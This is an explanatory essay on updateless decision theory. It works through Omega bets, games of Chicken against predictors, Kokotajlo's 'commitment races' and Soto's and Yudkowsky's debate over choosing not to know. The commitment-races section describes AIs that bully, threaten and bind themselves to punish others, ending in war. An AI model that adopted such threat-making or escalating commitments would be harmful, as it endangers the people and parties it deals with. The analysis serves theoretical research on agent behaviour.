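If honesty and cheating were equally likely beforehand, the chance that Omega is honest is now one third. The agent should not use this updated probability in the first formula, because it would then pay only if h had been above 4/103, or about 0.0388. At h = 0.03 it would refuse and give up a policy worth $51.50 on average.

This calculation is inconsistent. The request lowers the chance of honesty only because it rules out the cases where an honest Omega tosses heads. But the $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, so the agent would treat the coin as tails when it judges Omega's honesty and as undecided when it values the offer. An agent that consistently took the request as given would never pay, since it would be certain it couldn't receive the $10,000.

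Under the rule, the agent doesn't use the request as evidence against Omega's honesty. When an honest Omega fixed its offer, it hadn't tossed the coin, so it didn't know whether it would ask. A cheat did know, but the agent can't tell which kind of Omega it faces, so it averages over both using the original h. The formula already accounts for how often cheats ask, because it subtracts the full $100 for a cheat but only half of that for an honest Omega.

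The agent may use evidence that has nothing to do with the coin. Suppose h is 0.01, so that paying every Omega would lose $49.50 on average. Before the toss, a reference agency vouches for 90% of honest Omegas and 10% of cheats. The chance that an Omega with a reference is honest is 0.009/0.108, or about 8.3%. If an honest Omega predicts what the agent would do if the coin landed tails and the reference were the same, paying Omegas that have a reference gains about $321 on average. So the agent should pay only those Omegas.

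Earlier requests can also count as evidence. Suppose Omega returns every week with a new coin, and an honest Omega always reports the result truthfully and predicts what the agent would have done that week on tails. The agent starts with h = 0.5, and Omega asks for money every week. When Omega fixes its offer for the seventh week, both know about the first six requests, so the agent can take those as given, but not the seventh. Each request halves the odds that Omega is honest. The chance of honesty is 1/33 before the sixth toss, which is high enough to justify paying, but 1/65 before the seventh, which is too low. The agent therefore pays six times and then refuses, so a cheat gets at most $600.

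Omega might lie only about when it looked at the coin. Suppose it looks before deciding whether to make an offer, then asks for $100 on tails and leaves on heads. It asks exactly as often as an honest Omega, so the request isn't evidence of dishonesty. This Omega costs the agent only $50 on average, which lowers the threshold for h to 0.01.

### Choosing not to know

A party can also benefit from knowing less. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares to keep going. *Open-minded updatelessness* uses a version in which a predictor works out the agent's policy perfectly and moves first, and the agent sees that move before making its own. For illustration, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the one who dares gets 1.

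The predictor chooses its move in response to the agent's policy, so under the rule the agent doesn't take that move as given. If the agent's policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, the predictor will dare and the agent will get −1. If its policy is to always dare, the predictor will swerve and the agent will get 1, so the agent should adopt that policy.

The post adds a "crazy" type of predictor, which dares no matter what the agent's policy is. Such a predictor can still be rational, since it may prefer crashing or may have committed to a principle of fairness that the agent hasn't thought of. The predictor knows its own type but the agent doesn't, so the agent again has to average over the types. If c is the probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against either type. So the agent should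 always dare if c is below 2/11, or about 18%.

A sane predictor can act like the crazy type by avoiding any information about the agent. If it studies an agent that always dares, it has to swerve and gets −1. If it dares without looking, its move doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Under the rule, the agent then takes that move as given and swerves, and the predictor gets 1. The rule thus appears to reward other parties for staying ignorant of the agent.

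This is a serious problem if we apply the rule only from the moment when the predictor dares. But the predictor first decided not to look, possibly because it expected the agent to give way to anyone who didn't look. If so, it was responding to the agent's policy, but earlier and with less detailed information. The agent should then use what the predictor knew when it decided not to look.

Let d be the probability that the predictor could foresee how the agent treats parties that refuse to look. If it foresees that the agent will dare anyway, it looks and swerves. Otherwise it dares. A policy of daring is therefore worth d − 10(1 − d) to the agent, which is better than the −1 from swerving if d is above 9/11, or about 82%. So ignorance helps the predictor only if it is fairly thorough. The predictor must be unable to foresee even the agent's general attitude to parties that refuse to look,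 and the agent must know this.

A commenter on Martín Soto's essay about updatelessness suggested a deterrent with a smaller expected loss. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent should also go straight just often enough that the other driver does worse than by cooperating. Suppose cooperating means tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 to each driver on average. If the agent goes straight 10% of the time, a driver who has committed to going straight expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, slightly worse than cooperating. The agent expects −1.9 against such a driver. If a driver who foresees the policy cooperates instead, the policy is better than always giving way when d is above about 47%. Soto replied that the other driver might have a more elaborate response, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness isn't close enough to its own.

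### Commitment races

If choosing to know less can win a game of Chicken, both drivers may try it. *The "Commitment Races" problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), describes how this could go wrong for "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit as early as possible. If both throw out their wheels without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

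Who commits "first" depends on which commitments each agent has learned about when it chooses, not on clock time, and an agent can learn about commitments by reasoning as well as by looking. An agent may therefore want to commit before thinking very hard, in case it works out something about its opponent that would make it give way. Kokotajlo concedes that agents would weigh this against the benefits of thinking for longer, but expects them to commit much sooner than would be best for them collectively. They might then commit before they know enough to see what is wrong with the commitment.

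He says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he hadn't really been able to bind himself.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which neither side intends to bully the other. Two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

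The difference between the two standards can be small. Suppose the AIs have $100 to divide. The first AI's utility equals the money it gets, and the second's equals the square root of the money it gets. The first AI uses the Nash solution, which gives it $66.67, and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives it $38.20. If each insists on its share, their demands exceed the money available by less than $5, but both have committed to fighting over the difference.

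A more optimistic 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent not simulate the other party until it has made its own commitment. The agent chooses ignorance so that the other party's commitments can't influence it. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. They still thought the solution might work, but now because it would keep a slight overlap in demands from escalating into disaster if both sides raced to commit. The two AIs with $100 need this kind of protection.

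An agent that follows the rule without binding itself in advance would swerve for a driver who committed while knowing nothing about the agent, because it would take that commitment as given. It would lose 1 by swerving rather than 10 by crashing. But it risks mistaking a driver who expected it to swerve for one who knew nothing about it.

### Discovering a possibility one had missed

An agent may never have considered that a predictor could be crazy and dare no matter what. Suppose the agent in *Open-minded updatelessness* knows only about normal predictors and plans to dare whatever happens. It expects the predictor to swerve, and thinks of crazy predictors only after seeing this one dare. If the agent stays "closed-minded" and sticks to its plan, it will crash.

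An open-minded agent instead revises its prior. It assigns the new possibility the probability it now thinks it should have assigned at the outset, and follows the best policy compatible with what it has already done. This differs from updating because the agent doesn't take the predictor's move as given when it sets the new probability.

If the agent decides that it should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at 50%, it swerves, because always daring would have been worth 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 and swerving was worth −1. If it decides on 10%, it continues to dare, because that policy was worth −0.1. A normal predictor would not have dared against this policy, so the agent can now be certain that the predictor is crazy and that they are about to crash. Being open-minded protects the agent from losses under a policy it chose because it hadn't thought of something, but the agent can still lose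 by setting an observation aside.

A normal predictor may try to exploit an agent that revises its prior. If it foresees that the agent will discover crazy predictors and swerve, it can dare in order to cause that discovery. The post therefore also describes an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way. The post argues for the exploitable agent, because the agent that keeps its old policy can end up following one that is bad by its own revised prior. With a 50% chance of a crazy predictor, the exploitable agent gets −1 against both types, while the other agent gets 1 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy one.

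In the comments, Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again. Agents could influence each other's revised priors by making bizarre commitments that nobody had thought of. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent, which would give in once it became aware that such threats exist. The authors replied that an agent that had known about these possibilities from the start would have given in too. Other agents gain only by making an open-minded agent aware of things it would have wanted to know anyway, so it has less reason to fear thinking further.

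The reply works if the agent sets its new probability as though it hadn't seen the threat, which may be hard because the threat brought the possibility to mind. If one successful bluff leads the agent to conclude that such threats were always common, a normal predictor can create the prior it needs. The post doesn't settle how to assign these probabilities. It mentions a popular principle that keeps the ratios between one's old probabilities unchanged but doesn't determine how likely the new possibility should be.

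### Soto's objection

The agent in these cases has to work out what kind of party it is facing before it can decide which information to set aside. This makes Soto's objection to updateless theories in general especially awkward here. An agent can't find its place in Soto's lattice, which ranks commitments by the facts they set aside, by first learning every fact and then deciding which ones to use. Soto points out that if the procedure for deciding depends on all the information, other parties can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't depend on the information, the agent is just being updateless about it.

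The same problem affects the rule's first two steps, naming the other party and finding out what it knew. Suppose an agent in Chicken uses everything it sees to carry out these steps. When the predictor dares, the agent concludes that the predictor must be the crazy type, and swerves because a crazy predictor doesn't respond to policies. A normal predictor foresees this reasoning and dares, so the agent always gets −1 while believing that it is following the rule. Similarly, being asked for money could persuade an agent that Omega is a cheat, and a hitchhiker in the city could decide that the driver must have been a trusting man who would have taken anybody.

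To avoid this, the agent has to identify the party without relying on behaviour that the party may have chosen in response to the agent's policy, or on outcomes that the party didn't yet know. The agent may use Omega's references, the driver's reputation, or what it knew about predictors before the game. These are often enough, but they can leave several kinds of party possible, and the agent then has to weigh them by a prior that the rule doesn't supply. For example, the agent should always dare if it thinks the chance of a crazy predictor is 17%, but give way if it thinks the chance is 19%.

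Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn things or being terrified of information. An updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. He thinks such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless someone perversely punishes it for knowing something and the punisher loses by doing so.

XOR blackmail supports him. An evidential decision theorist expects to lose $10,990 if the post arrives and $10,000 if it doesn't, so she would pay up to $990 beforehand to have someone intercept her letters. An agent whose policy is to refuse to pay the blackmailer has no reason to do this, and if the letter would prompt her to call an exterminator, never reading it would lose her $4,000 on average. More generally, an agent can always adopt a policy of ignoring an observation, so being able to observe more can't lower the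 value of its best policy as long as others respond only to its policy.

Soto agreed, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared of information. He worries that an agent has to decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on a piece of information, and may decide wrongly. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to cooperate. Soto answers that this is more like beating a copy of oneself than beating a human at Go, because the other side's ability to find new tricks grows with the agent's intelligence.

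Suppose two such agents meet in Chicken. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will dare regardless, and a 90% chance that the other will foresee its policy and give way. Each therefore adopts a policy of always daring, which it values at −0.1. Neither is afraid to learn what the other has decided, and each may find out well before they meet. They still crash, because each chose to dare whatever it learned.
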